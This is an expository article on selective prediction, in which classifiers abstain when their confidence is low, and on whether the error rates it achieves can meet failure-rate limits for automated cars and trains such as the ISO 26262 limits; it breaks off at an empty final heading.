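# Selective prediction and the failure rates required for safety in road vehicles and railways

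## Selective prediction and the safety question

In selective prediction, also called classification with a reject option, a machine learning model answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. This lowers the error rate among the answers it gives, which makes the technique attractive for the camera systems that detect pedestrians, signs and obstacles in automated cars and trains. Engineers who approve such vehicles work with numerical limits on dangerous failures, some of them very strict. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a limit for road vehicles of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour, or one failure in a hundred million hours.

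A model that errs in 0.1% of its accepted answers would count as excellent in most of machine learning, but a safety engineer may still call it unusable. Goldman and Tsotsos give a more extreme example, in which a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car because the acceptable rate is one failure in 10⁹. Their comparison assumes a limit stated per image, whereas standards state limits per hour or per use, and converting between them is far from straightforward. Work on object detection often cites safety as its motive, but Aravantinos and Schlicht observed in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that it seldom makes the connection to safety engineering precise.

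### How a classifier abstains

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example an image to "obstacle" or "clear track". With each answer it can give a confidence score. In neural networks the simplest score comes from the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one; the largest of them serves as the score. Selective prediction adds a threshold, τ. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, write the rule in a form that has become standard, where f(x) is the answer to input x and s is the score:

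output = f(x) if s(x, f(x)) ≥ τ, and "abstain" otherwise.

Three quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of all inputs on which the model answers. The selective error rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong; the literature calls it selective risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define both through a selection function g, which in the simplest case equals 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains. If ℓ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and E stands for the average over all inputs, then

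coverage = E[g]

selective error rate = E[ℓ · g] / E[g]

remaining error rate = selective error rate × coverage = E[ℓ · g].

The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts and gets wrong. The term comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, in which Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues identify confident wrong answers as the most critical outcome for safety. In their example, a network that confidently labels a pedestrian as a static object may cause a collision. The same mistake made with low confidence can trigger a fallback, which is the action the system takes when the classifier abstains, such as braking or handing over control.

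Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 images and gets 50 of them wrong. A threshold then rejects 100 images, including 40 of the 50 errors. This sorts the images into four groups, according to whether each was classified correctly and whether it was rejected. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) uses these four groups to compare rejection methods.

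| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| Wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 90%. The selective error rate is 10/900, or about 1.1%, and the remaining error rate is 10/1,000, or 1%, down from 5% without a threshold. The confidence score is useful here because errors are concentrated among the rejected images. The ratio of wrong to correct answers is 40 to 60 in that group and 50 to 950 overall, so the odds of an error are nearly 13 times higher among rejected images than overall.

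Classification quality, one measure that Condessa and colleagues propose, counts a decision as right if the system accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. By that measure the threshold makes the system slightly worse. The share of right decisions falls from 95% to 93%, because the system rejects 60 correct answers and only 40 wrong ones. Whether the threshold is still worth using depends on how much more harm is done by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a correct one. It would be a poor choice for film recommendations but may be a very good one for braking decisions.

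### From Chow's rule to the risk-coverage trade-off

Selective prediction first appeared in Chow (1957), which treated automatic character recognition as a problem of statistical inference and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best possible rejection rule and a general relation between the error and reject probabilities.

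Chow's rule follows from assigning a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, ρ to an abstention and 0 to a correct answer. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should abstain whenever 1 − p is greater than ρ. In the example, answering everything gives a total penalty of 50, while using the threshold gives 10 + 100ρ, so the threshold is better if ρ is less than 0.4. If a collision is a thousand times worse than a needless stop, ρ is 0.001 and the system should accept only answers that are at least 99.9% likely to be correct.

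This works as long as p is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead. Softmax scores do contain errors, and Henne and colleagues note that they are often overconfident. The problem gets worse as the target error rate falls. To hold the selective error rate at one in 10⁸, the accepted answers would need an average probability of 0.99999999 of being correct, and the system would have to identify those answers from their scores.

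Some errors are harder to detect from a score than others. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs the model cannot classify correctly even though it has seen similar ones, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A blurred shape at dusk might call for ambiguity rejection, while fallen machinery of a kind absent from the training set might call for novelty rejection. A score taken from the classifier's own output can be high for a novel input, because both the classification and the score are extrapolated from the training data.

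El-Yaniv and Wiener gave selective prediction its modern framework by asking which combinations of error and coverage any learning method could achieve. They called the relation between the two the risk-coverage trade-off. At one end of the curve, the model answers every input, whatever the resulting error rate. At the other end, it must never be wrong. A model can always meet that requirement by rejecting every input, so the interesting question is how many inputs it can answer without error.

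Their answer depends on the set of candidate classifiers from which the learner chooses. If the set is finite and one candidate is perfect, the learner can keep every candidate that fits the training data and answer only when they all agree. The perfect candidate is always among them, so these answers are always right, and the guaranteed upper limit on the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, this guarantee can vanish. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of inputs on which any learner that ensures zero error must reject everything. They concluded that very small error rates may in general require very high rejection rates. This is a worst case, and they also found kinds of data for which a learner can avoid all errors and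 still answer on a substantial share of inputs. But even these favourable results assume that one of the candidates is perfect, which nobody can take for granted with street scenes.

### What safety engineers count

*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of machine learning in cars, takes safety to mean "freedom from unacceptable risk" of injury or damage to health. A hazard is a condition that can lead to such harm, for example a train running towards an obstacle that its detection system has not reported.

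Classification errors do not all contribute equally to hazards. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, separate misses, in which the system fails to report an object that is present, from false alarms, in which it reports an object that does not exist. A miss may keep the vehicle from braking, and a false alarm may make it brake hard unnecessarily, which endangers a driver following too closely. Many errors of both kinds have no effect. For example, missing the car ahead does no harm if that car is pulling away, and a false alarm in the neighbouring lane may not change the vehicle's behaviour. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) likewise distinguishes an error, which is a malfunction of the neural network, from a failure, which is a malfunction of the whole driving system.

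For a function in continuous use, engineers count dangerous failures per hour. For a function needed only now and then, they use the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion that calls for the function, such as meeting an obstacle. The choice of measure changes the number a great deal. The general safety standard sorts its requirements into four integrity levels, and for the strictest, Goldman and Tsotsos list limits of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and 10⁻⁴ failures per demand.

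Neither figure has the same denominator as a remaining error rate. Suppose the 1,000 images come from 1,000 separate stretches of railway track, 50 of which have an obstacle on them, and the 10 accepted errors consist of 4 misses and 6 false alarms. The remaining error rate is 1%, but the classifier has missed 4 of the 50 obstacles without abstaining, so its probability of failure on demand is 8%, assuming the fallback works whenever it abstains. If 500 of the stretches had obstacles, the same 4 misses would give a probability of 0.8%, while the remaining error rate would still be 1%.

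Oboril and colleagues define the mean time between failures as one divided by the failure rate, so a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means an average of 10⁸ hours between failures. A year has 8,760 hours, so a single machine running day and night would fail about once in 11,400 years, and a car driven for one hour a day about once in 274,000 years. No car lasts that long, so the rate is easier to interpret for a fleet. A million such cars drive 365 million hours a year and would have three or four failures annually. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, they would have about 37.

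### The argument against relying on abstention

The case that selective prediction falls short of what road and rail safety require has four premises:

1. Safety in road vehicles and railways requires very low rates of dangerous failure.
2. Selective prediction leaves a higher error rate than that at any coverage with which a vehicle could still do its job.
3. Engineers can compare the two rates, after converting them to the same unit.
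4. Neither more testing nor more abstention makes up the shortfall.

Therefore selective prediction alone cannot carry the claim that the vehicle is safe.

Premise 1 seems the best supported of the four, since limits such as 10⁻⁸ per hour have been published. How strict it is depends on how the limit was derived. A limit for a whole vehicle is not itself a limit for its classifier, and a limit per demand can be numerically thousands of times larger than a limit per hour.

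Premise 2 has to be tested by measurement. The worst-case results of El-Yaniv and Wiener make it plausible but don't settle it for any particular detector. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the ideal as a classifier with a "dial" that sets the true error rate while keeping coverage as high as possible. Under Premise 2, the lowest error rate the dial can set on real images is still well above the safety limit, or the classifier reaches that limit only by declining to answer most of the time.

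The comparison in premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Oboril and colleagues model the collision rate as the rate of perception errors multiplied by the probability that the vehicle is in a situation where such an error causes a collision. If these situations are rare, the collision rate can be low even when the error rate is fairly high. But the multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent, and darkness or heavy rain could plausibly make both more likely. Errors on successive images may also depend on each other. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) models a sign detector that examines a sequence of images and treats each missed image as a random failure with a constant probability, but it also describes the worst case, in which the detector fails on every image in the sequence and taking more images of the same sign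 doesn't help.

An average can also mislead by hiding differences between groups. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a common method of choosing the threshold so that the average error rate stays within a budget. When they changed the mix of question groups, the method exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials. Their models answered multiple-choice questions, so the percentage does not measure how often camera systems would fail this way. But a detector can similarly meet its target across all driving and still miss it for pedestrians at night.

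Premise 4 has a statistical part and a practical part. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) accepts that a perception component may occasionally overlook an object and notes that estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes large amounts of data. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that larger image collections will not help, because in many domains nobody can draw a representative sample of the images a system will encounter. On the practical side, a classifier that always abstains makes no classification errors, but Henne and colleagues note that the vehicle would stay in fallback mode permanently and never provide its intended function. Each abstention also relies on the fallback, which has its own failure rate.

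## Error rates that selective prediction achieves

Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly measured how much abstention lowers the error rate of image classifiers. In the best results on small, simple pictures, about one in a thousand accepted answers is wrong. On more varied photographs, the selective error rate is usually between 1% and 5%, and reaching 1% can mean rejecting half of the images.

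### Building a selective classifier

The simplest method needs no extra training. An engineer runs a trained network on labelled images it was not trained on and records, for each image, the largest softmax value and whether the answer was right. Sorting the images by softmax value shows how many errors would get past any threshold. The engineer then fixes a threshold and tests it on fresh images. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used 45,000 images for training, 1,000 for setting the threshold, 10,000 for the final test and another 4,000 for intermediate steps. The separation matters because a network is nearly always right, and very confident, on its own training images, so a threshold chosen on those would let through far too many errors later.

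Chow's rule needs true probabilities, but a threshold chosen from data works as long as wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, therefore uses softmax values to rank answers, and adds a statistical guarantee to the chosen threshold.

Other scores are meant to improve the ranking. Entropy measures how widely the softmax values are spread over the classes, but in Gogulapati's test it ranked the images almost the same way as the largest softmax value did. A bigger change is to use a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The system averages their softmax outputs. If one network wrongly gives "pedestrian" a value of 0.98 and a second gives it only 0.30, the average is 0.64, and a threshold can catch an error that the first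 network alone would have let through. However, every network has to process every image. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by running it many times with different parts randomly switched off.

A network can also learn its confidence score during training. In the version that Henne and colleagues tested, a second output gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. The training procedure mixes the softmax output p with the correct answer y, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others:

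p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y

loss = −log p′(right class) − λ · log c

A low c mixes more of the correct answer into the prediction, which reduces the first part of the loss but increases the second. Suppose λ = 1 and the network gives the right class a probability of only 0.2. The loss is 1.61 with c = 1 and 1.20 with c = 0.5, so training pushes c down. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 with c = 1 and 0.74 with c = 0.5, so training pushes c up. After training, when no correct answer is available, c serves as the confidence score.

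SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, goes further and trains the classifier and the selection function together. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, who extend it to numerical predictions, describe its design. A shared network feeds a classifier and a selection head, whose output g can take any value from 0 to 1. With ℓ as the loss on each image, training minimises

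average(ℓ · g) / average(g) + λ · max(0, target coverage − average(g))²

The first term is a softened selective error rate. A network could lower this term by accepting only a few very easy images, so the second term adds a penalty when coverage falls below the target. If the target is 80% and the network accepts 70%, the penalty is 0.01 · λ. A third output, the auxiliary head, learns to classify all images, including those the selection head rejects. Without it, the shared layers would overfit to the accepted images. Engineers discard this head after training.

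Joint training optimizes the classifier mainly for the inputs it will answer. It is less convenient than setting a threshold on a trained network, because each target coverage needs its own model.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective error rate against coverage as the threshold moves. Gogulapati's experiment gives a typical one. The network was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, and the data came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, dog and automobile. These are the results with entropy as the score:

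| Coverage | Accepted images | Accepted errors | Selective error rate | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 708 | 7.08% | 7.08% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 281 | 3.12% | 2.81% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 98 | 1.23% | 0.98% |
| 70% | 7,000 | 43 | 0.61% | 0.43% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The earliest rejections remove the most errors. The first 1,000 rejected images include 427 errors, the next 1,000 include 183, and the 1,000 after that include 55. Lowering coverage from 70% to 50% rejects another 2,000 images but removes only 35 errors, or about one per 57 images. The last row has only 8 errors in 5,000 answers, so the true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.3%. The experiment also trained only one network.

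For comparison, consider an ideal score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this ideal as their yardstick. If a is the accuracy without rejection and c is the coverage, the ideal selective error rate is

0 if c ≤ a, and 1 − a/c if c > a.

Gogulapati's network classified 9,292 of the 10,000 images correctly, so an ideal confidence score would have removed every error at about 93% coverage. With the actual score, 281 errors remained at 90% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot use the term "selective classification gap" for the difference between the accuracy achieved with an ideal score and with the actual score at the same coverage.

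The risk-coverage curves of different networks can cross, so single-number summaries can mislead. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 523 networks in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer, and had a smaller area under its risk-coverage curve. But its selective error rate never fell below 5% at any coverage, while that of ViT-B/32-SAM stayed below 5% at all coverages under 50%. The less accurate network was therefore the better choice at the low-error end of the curve, which a safety engineer would care about most.

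### Results from 2017 to 2026

Geifman and El-Yaniv brought selective prediction to deep neural networks in 2017. In their best-known result, a network called ResNet-50 answered 59% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and was wrong on 1.9% of those it answered. This result is usually quoted as 2% error at 60% coverage.

This was top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the network's five best guesses. A braking system has to act on one answer. A ResNet-50's top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, was 4.7% when it answered 49% of the images and 1.6% when it answered 26%.

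Henne and colleagues designed the Fraunhofer benchmark, published in 2020, for safety applications. They compared softmax, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs, ensembles of seven networks, learned confidence, and evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output an amount of evidence for each class. Ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three image datasets.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the remaining error rate fell from 0.3% to below 0.1% with only a slight loss of correct answers. Coverage therefore stayed close to 100%, and the selective error rate was also about 0.1%. Henne and colleagues caution that differences on MNIST often involve only a few images.

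CIFAR-10 was harder. A threshold that left 75% of all inputs both accepted and correct reduced the remaining error rate, which is the share of all inputs that were accepted but misclassified, from almost 12% to 2%. Coverage was therefore 77%, and the selective error rate was 2/77, or 2.6%. The threshold rejected about 10 of every 12 errors and roughly 13 of every 88 correct answers.

The third collection was the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes. Moderate thresholds again removed errors while rejecting few correct answers. Softmax performed surprisingly close to dropout and learned confidence, but its curve stopped earlier, so the other methods could reach lower remaining error rates. Henne and colleagues left evidential deep learning out of the comparison because it performed so badly on the signs.

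In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022) tested a small network that had an error rate of 9.52% on the same signs. A softmax threshold of 0.8 rejected 14.81% of the images and cut the remaining error rate to 2.29%. They also trained a second network, a monitor, to recognise images on which the classifier was likely to do badly. The monitor cut the remaining error rate to 2.11% but rejected 44.69% of the images.

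Dividing the remaining error rate by coverage gives a selective error rate of 2.7% for the threshold and 3.8% for the monitor, which reverses the order of the two methods. An answer accepted by the monitor was therefore more likely to be wrong than one accepted by the threshold. The monitor had the lower remaining error rate only because it accepted so few answers. Its one advantage was that it caught errors across the whole range of softmax values, including the confident errors that a threshold lets through.

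The classifier in this experiment was also weak to begin with. Scholz and colleagues note that others had used the same type of network with better-prepared data and reached error rates below 1% on the signs, which is lower than either rejection method achieved in this experiment.

Galil and colleagues report the strongest ImageNet results. The best of the 523 networks they tested, a vision transformer, had a top-1 error of 5% at 80% coverage and 1% at 47% coverage. The table below converts these and other results into both kinds of error rate.

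| Test | Year | Coverage | Selective error rate | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5, ResNet-50 | 2017 | 59% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet, top-1, ResNet-50 | 2017 | 49% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet, top-1, ResNet-50 | 2017 | 26% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 2020 | 77% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| German traffic signs, softmax | 2022 | 85% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet, top-1, vision transformer | 2023 | 80% | 5% | 4.0% |
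| ImageNet, top-1, vision transformer | 2023 | 47% | 1% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, entropy | 2026 | 50% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

Recent research still deals mostly with error rates of 1% or more. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) tests its method on ImageNet networks with 81% to 82% accuracy and uses a default target error rate of 5%. *SIEVES* (2026) measures coverage at seven target error rates from 1% to 30%, on questions about images unlike those in the training data. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Ortiz reduced the error rate on questions about short videos from 23.6% to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older general-purpose model.

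Comparable figures for driving and rail are scarcer. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) applies abstention to a system that monitors the driver, on the grounds that missing a dangerous state can be worse than abstaining and triggering a safety intervention. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) presents what it describes as the first benchmark suite for perception of a train's surroundings, including the detection of tracks and objects, whereas cars have had public benchmarks such as KITTI and nuScenes for years. Until researchers publish risk-coverage curves for obstacle detection on roads and tracks, the argument that selective prediction falls short there relies partly on analogy with results for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

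### Why some errors survive rejection

Rabanser and Papernot split the gap between a real risk-coverage curve and the ideal one into five parts:

gap ≤ ambiguity + model limits + ranking errors + sampling noise + other causes

The last part covers imperfect training and distribution shift. The formula gives an upper limit on the gap, and its parts can affect each other. For instance, a larger network may both classify and rank better.

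Ambiguity is the chance that even the best possible classifier would be wrong on the accepted inputs, for example because a sign is too blurred to read. Rabanser and Papernot measured its effect on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, that record how much human labellers disagreed about each picture. Accuracy at a given coverage was lower when there was more disagreement. The system can reject an ambiguous image if its score is low. Ambiguity is a problem when the score is high anyway, or when the system must cover so many inputs that it has to accept doubtful images.

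Model limits are the errors that a better classifier would avoid. Rabanser and Papernot compared a simple network with two larger ones on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, and the larger ones came closer to the ideal curve.

Ranking errors arise when the score puts some inputs in the wrong order. Let η be the true probability that the classifier answers an input correctly. At a given coverage, the ideal selective classifier would accept the inputs with the highest η. The ranking error is the average η of those inputs minus the average η of the inputs that the real classifier accepts. In Gogulapati's test, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored lower than a randomly chosen right one about 92% of the time, but the other 8% of pairs include the confident mistakes that pass even a strict threshold.

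More information does not always improve the ranking. Gogulapati combined softmax and entropy with a third signal, the distance between an image's internal representation and the average representation of its predicted class. At 50% coverage, the combined score left 34 errors, compared with 8 for entropy alone. Geifman and El-Yaniv found a similar result on ImageNet. At 60% coverage, top-1 error was more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout and 10% with plain softmax.

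Calibration, a common remedy for overconfidence, also does little to improve the ranking. A score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Galil and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary stock-market models. The first is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The second is right only 40% of the time, and gives right answers a score of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4. It is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.5 removes all of its errors. A correction that turns every 0.99 into 0.90 and every 0.95 into 0.80 reduces overconfidence but keeps the scores in the same order, so the system accepts the same inputs as before at any given coverage.

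Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, is a partial exception. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax step, which can change how two images rank. Suppose the raw outputs for three classes are 4, 2 and −10 for one image and 4, 1.2 and 1.2 for another. The top softmax values are 0.88 and 0.89, so the second image ranks higher. Dividing the raw outputs by 2 changes the top values to 0.73 and 0.67, so the first image now ranks higher.

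Researchers disagree about how much this helps in practice. Galil and colleagues report that temperature scaling consistently improved ranking across their ImageNet networks. Rabanser and Papernot found that it improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged in three networks tested on CIFAR-100. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most in their tests, because averaging different networks can reorder the images much more freely than temperature scaling can.

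Confident errors set a floor under the selective error rate. Suppose 0.1% of all inputs are errors with the same distribution of confidence scores as correct answers. A threshold that rejects half of the correct answers will also reject about half of these errors. The remaining error rate falls to 0.05%, but the selective error rate is still 0.1%, and a stricter threshold won't lower it. Real networks can have a high floor, as with EfficientNet-V2-XL, where more than 5% of the most confident answers were wrong. Gogulapati's curve was still falling at 50% coverage, so that network's floor, if it has one, must be below 0.16%.

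Networks make confident errors partly because training rewards them for giving the right class a softmax value close to 1 on the training images. A large network can come very close on nearly all of them. Gogulapati's final training loss of 0.0068 corresponds to a typical value of 0.993 for the right class. On new images the network was almost as confident, with an average top softmax value of 0.981, but its accuracy was only 92.4%. Many of its mistakes were between similar classes. It classified 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, which together make up nearly a fifth of its 708 errors.

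The same limit applies to language models. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a small network to estimate whether a model would reach the right answer to a mathematics problem while the model was still working on it. The model, Qwen2.5, solved 43% of the problems without abstention. When the system abandoned the least promising 90%, 9% of the remaining answers were still wrong, compared with 25% for the best alternative method. Ideal estimates would have left no errors, because the model could solve 43% of the problems and the system answered only 10%.

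### Distribution shift

All these curves may not hold if the images met in use differ from those used to set the threshold, because both the classifier and its confidence score can get worse. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports results for an eye-disease classifier whose threshold was set to give 95% accuracy and then left unchanged. On test images from the original source, the classifier answered 88% of cases and was wrong on 5.3% of those. On two collections from other sources, it was wrong on 15.0% and 33.5% of the cases it answered.

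The score responded to the change, as coverage fell to 67% and 59% on the two outside collections. But the extra rejections were far too few to keep the error rate on target. The remaining errors rose from 4.7% of all images to about 10% and 20%.

Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern under controlled conditions. They corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures with increasing severity, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had not supplied any training data. The curves fell further below the ideal as the shift grew stronger. A threshold set on clear summer images could fail similarly in snow, though engineers would have to measure the size of the effect for each detector.

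Reducing the information in the input can have a milder effect. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash only 6 frames from each video, down from as many as 18, and asked the same 300 questions. In this test, the unchanged threshold kept the selective error rate at about 9%, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that its confidence does not track how much evidence it has. But coverage fell because confidence was below the threshold on more questions, a change that the median did not reflect.

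Error estimates become unreliable when new data differ greatly from the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods of attaching an error range to a numerical prediction. The data included concrete older than any sample in the training set and aircraft engines with a new type of fault. Each range was supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. Under the strongest shifts, the ranges from the 11 methods that always gave an answer contained it only 40% to 75% of the time on average.

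The twelfth method could abstain, and under strong shift it refused to answer 85% of the cases. This kept the share of its answers that contained the true value close to 95% overall, but on the concrete data, where it gave few answers, the share was only 67%. Lawal and colleagues also found that tuning a method on data from the original conditions did not show whether it would improve under strong shift.

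### Will better models close the gap?

Results on ImageNet have improved with newer networks. At a coverage of just under 50%, the top-1 error of accepted answers fell from 4.7% in 2017 to 1% in 2023. At an error rate of about 5%, coverage rose from 49% to 80%. Engineers can choose a network for how well its confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, as well as for its accuracy. Galil and colleagues found that distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, improved this ranking more than any other training method they compared.

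But a fivefold improvement is small compared with the reduction still needed. If the error rate at half coverage kept falling at the same pace, it would take another 18 years to get from 1% to 0.01%. Two data points are too few for a forecast, and the 523 networks do not include the strongest vision models of 2026, so the calculation shows only that ordinary progress on this benchmark would not reach very low error rates soon.

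More accurate networks are not always better at abstaining either. Henne and colleagues tested two networks of nearly equal accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the larger one's softmax scores were much less useful for removing errors. Among the 523 ImageNet networks, larger and more accurate networks ranked their answers better in one design family and worse in another.

The comparison with ImageNet may also understate what vehicles can achieve. An obstacle detector does not have to tell 1,000 categories apart, and confusing two breeds of dog does not matter if the train brakes for both. But it has to find small, distant objects in poor light, and it may encounter objects missing from its training data. Accuracy gains on ImageNet are therefore weak evidence about obstacle detection in either direction. Risk-coverage curves for missed obstacles, measured on roads and railways under the vehicles' operating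 conditions, would be more useful.

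## How required failure rates are derived for road vehicles

Most safety work on automated cars follows three documents. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, ISO 21448 covers fault-free systems that perceive or decide badly, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence. None of them sets an error rate for an image classifier. The most quoted figure, 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, is an ISO 26262 limit on hardware faults. Engineers have to derive a limit for a perception system from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, and the result depends heavily on the traffic situation.

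### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 starts from hazardous events, each of which pairs a malfunction with a driving situation, such as full braking without cause on a busy motorway. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the three scales engineers use to rate every event. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, which is how likely the situation is, runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

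The three ratings determine the integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D. The standard gives the result in a table, but for events rated at least S1, E1 and C1, adding the three class numbers leads to the same answer:

| Sum of the class numbers | Result | Number of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | 1 |
| 9 | ASIL C | 3 |
| 8 | ASIL B | 6 |
| 7 | ASIL A | 8 |
| 6 or less | QM | 18 |

QM stands for quality management and means that the event needs no ASIL. A car suddenly steering out of its lane at speed is an ASIL D event. The outcome can be fatal (S3), cars spend much of their time at speed (E4) and the driver can hardly correct the mistake (C3), which gives a sum of 10. If the malfunction were dangerous only in an uncommon situation (E2), the sum would be 8 and the event would be ASIL B.

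Abbaspour and colleagues give unintended airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D, and failures of front cameras or brake lights as examples of ASIL B. They expect some systems to move to higher ASILs as automation increases, because someone who is not driving can do less to prevent harm.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes an ASIL as the degree of rigour with which engineers have to reduce a risk, so it is not an error rate. For software, this means choosing development methods from tables, one of which covers ways of handling errors. For ASIL C, the standard highly recommends only one of these methods, graceful degradation, in which the system carries on with reduced functions. For ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which separate channels do the same job.

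### Where 10⁻⁸ per hour comes from

ISO 26262 also sets numerical limits on how often hardware may fail at random. Electronic parts sometimes fail this way, for example when a particle strike flips a bit in a chip, and no design can rule this out completely. Engineers measure the rate of such failures in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) gives the limits as less than 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ failures per hour) for ASIL D and less than 100 FIT for ASIL B and C.

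To check a design against the limit, engineers look up the failure rate of each part and combine the rates in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts lead to a dangerous failure of the system. Each part can use only a share of the total. The Arm study allotted an accelerator, a circuit that runs neural networks, a share in proportion to its area on the chip, which came to between 0.12 and 0.27 FIT, depending on the version. The accelerator produces one result every 0.3 milliseconds, so this share allows it to corrupt far fewer than one result in 10¹⁵.

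This low figure covers only results that a hardware fault has changed. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, studied the same kind of fault by flipping single bits while networks were running. In one case, the steering angle changed from about 157 to −46 degrees. Restricting the values that can pass between a network's layers cut the share of faults that corrupted a classifier's output from 14.92% to 0.44%. Experiments like this treat the network's output without a fault as correct, so overlooking a pedestrian while the hardware is working correctly does not count towards the failure rate.

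ISO 26262 sets no such number for software because it treats software failures as systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause that only a design change can remove. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that this applies to neural networks. A very low failure rate is acceptable in a hardware part, but at every ASIL, engineers have to treat each failure in a software test as serious and assess it carefully. Machine learning models nearly always make some errors on their test data. Abstention reduces the number of errors, but engineers still have to assess each one that remains. The CIFAR-10 network in Gogulapati's experiment made 8 errors at 50% coverage, each of which would be a bug to fix in conventional software.

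### Is the hardware limit a fair target for a classifier?

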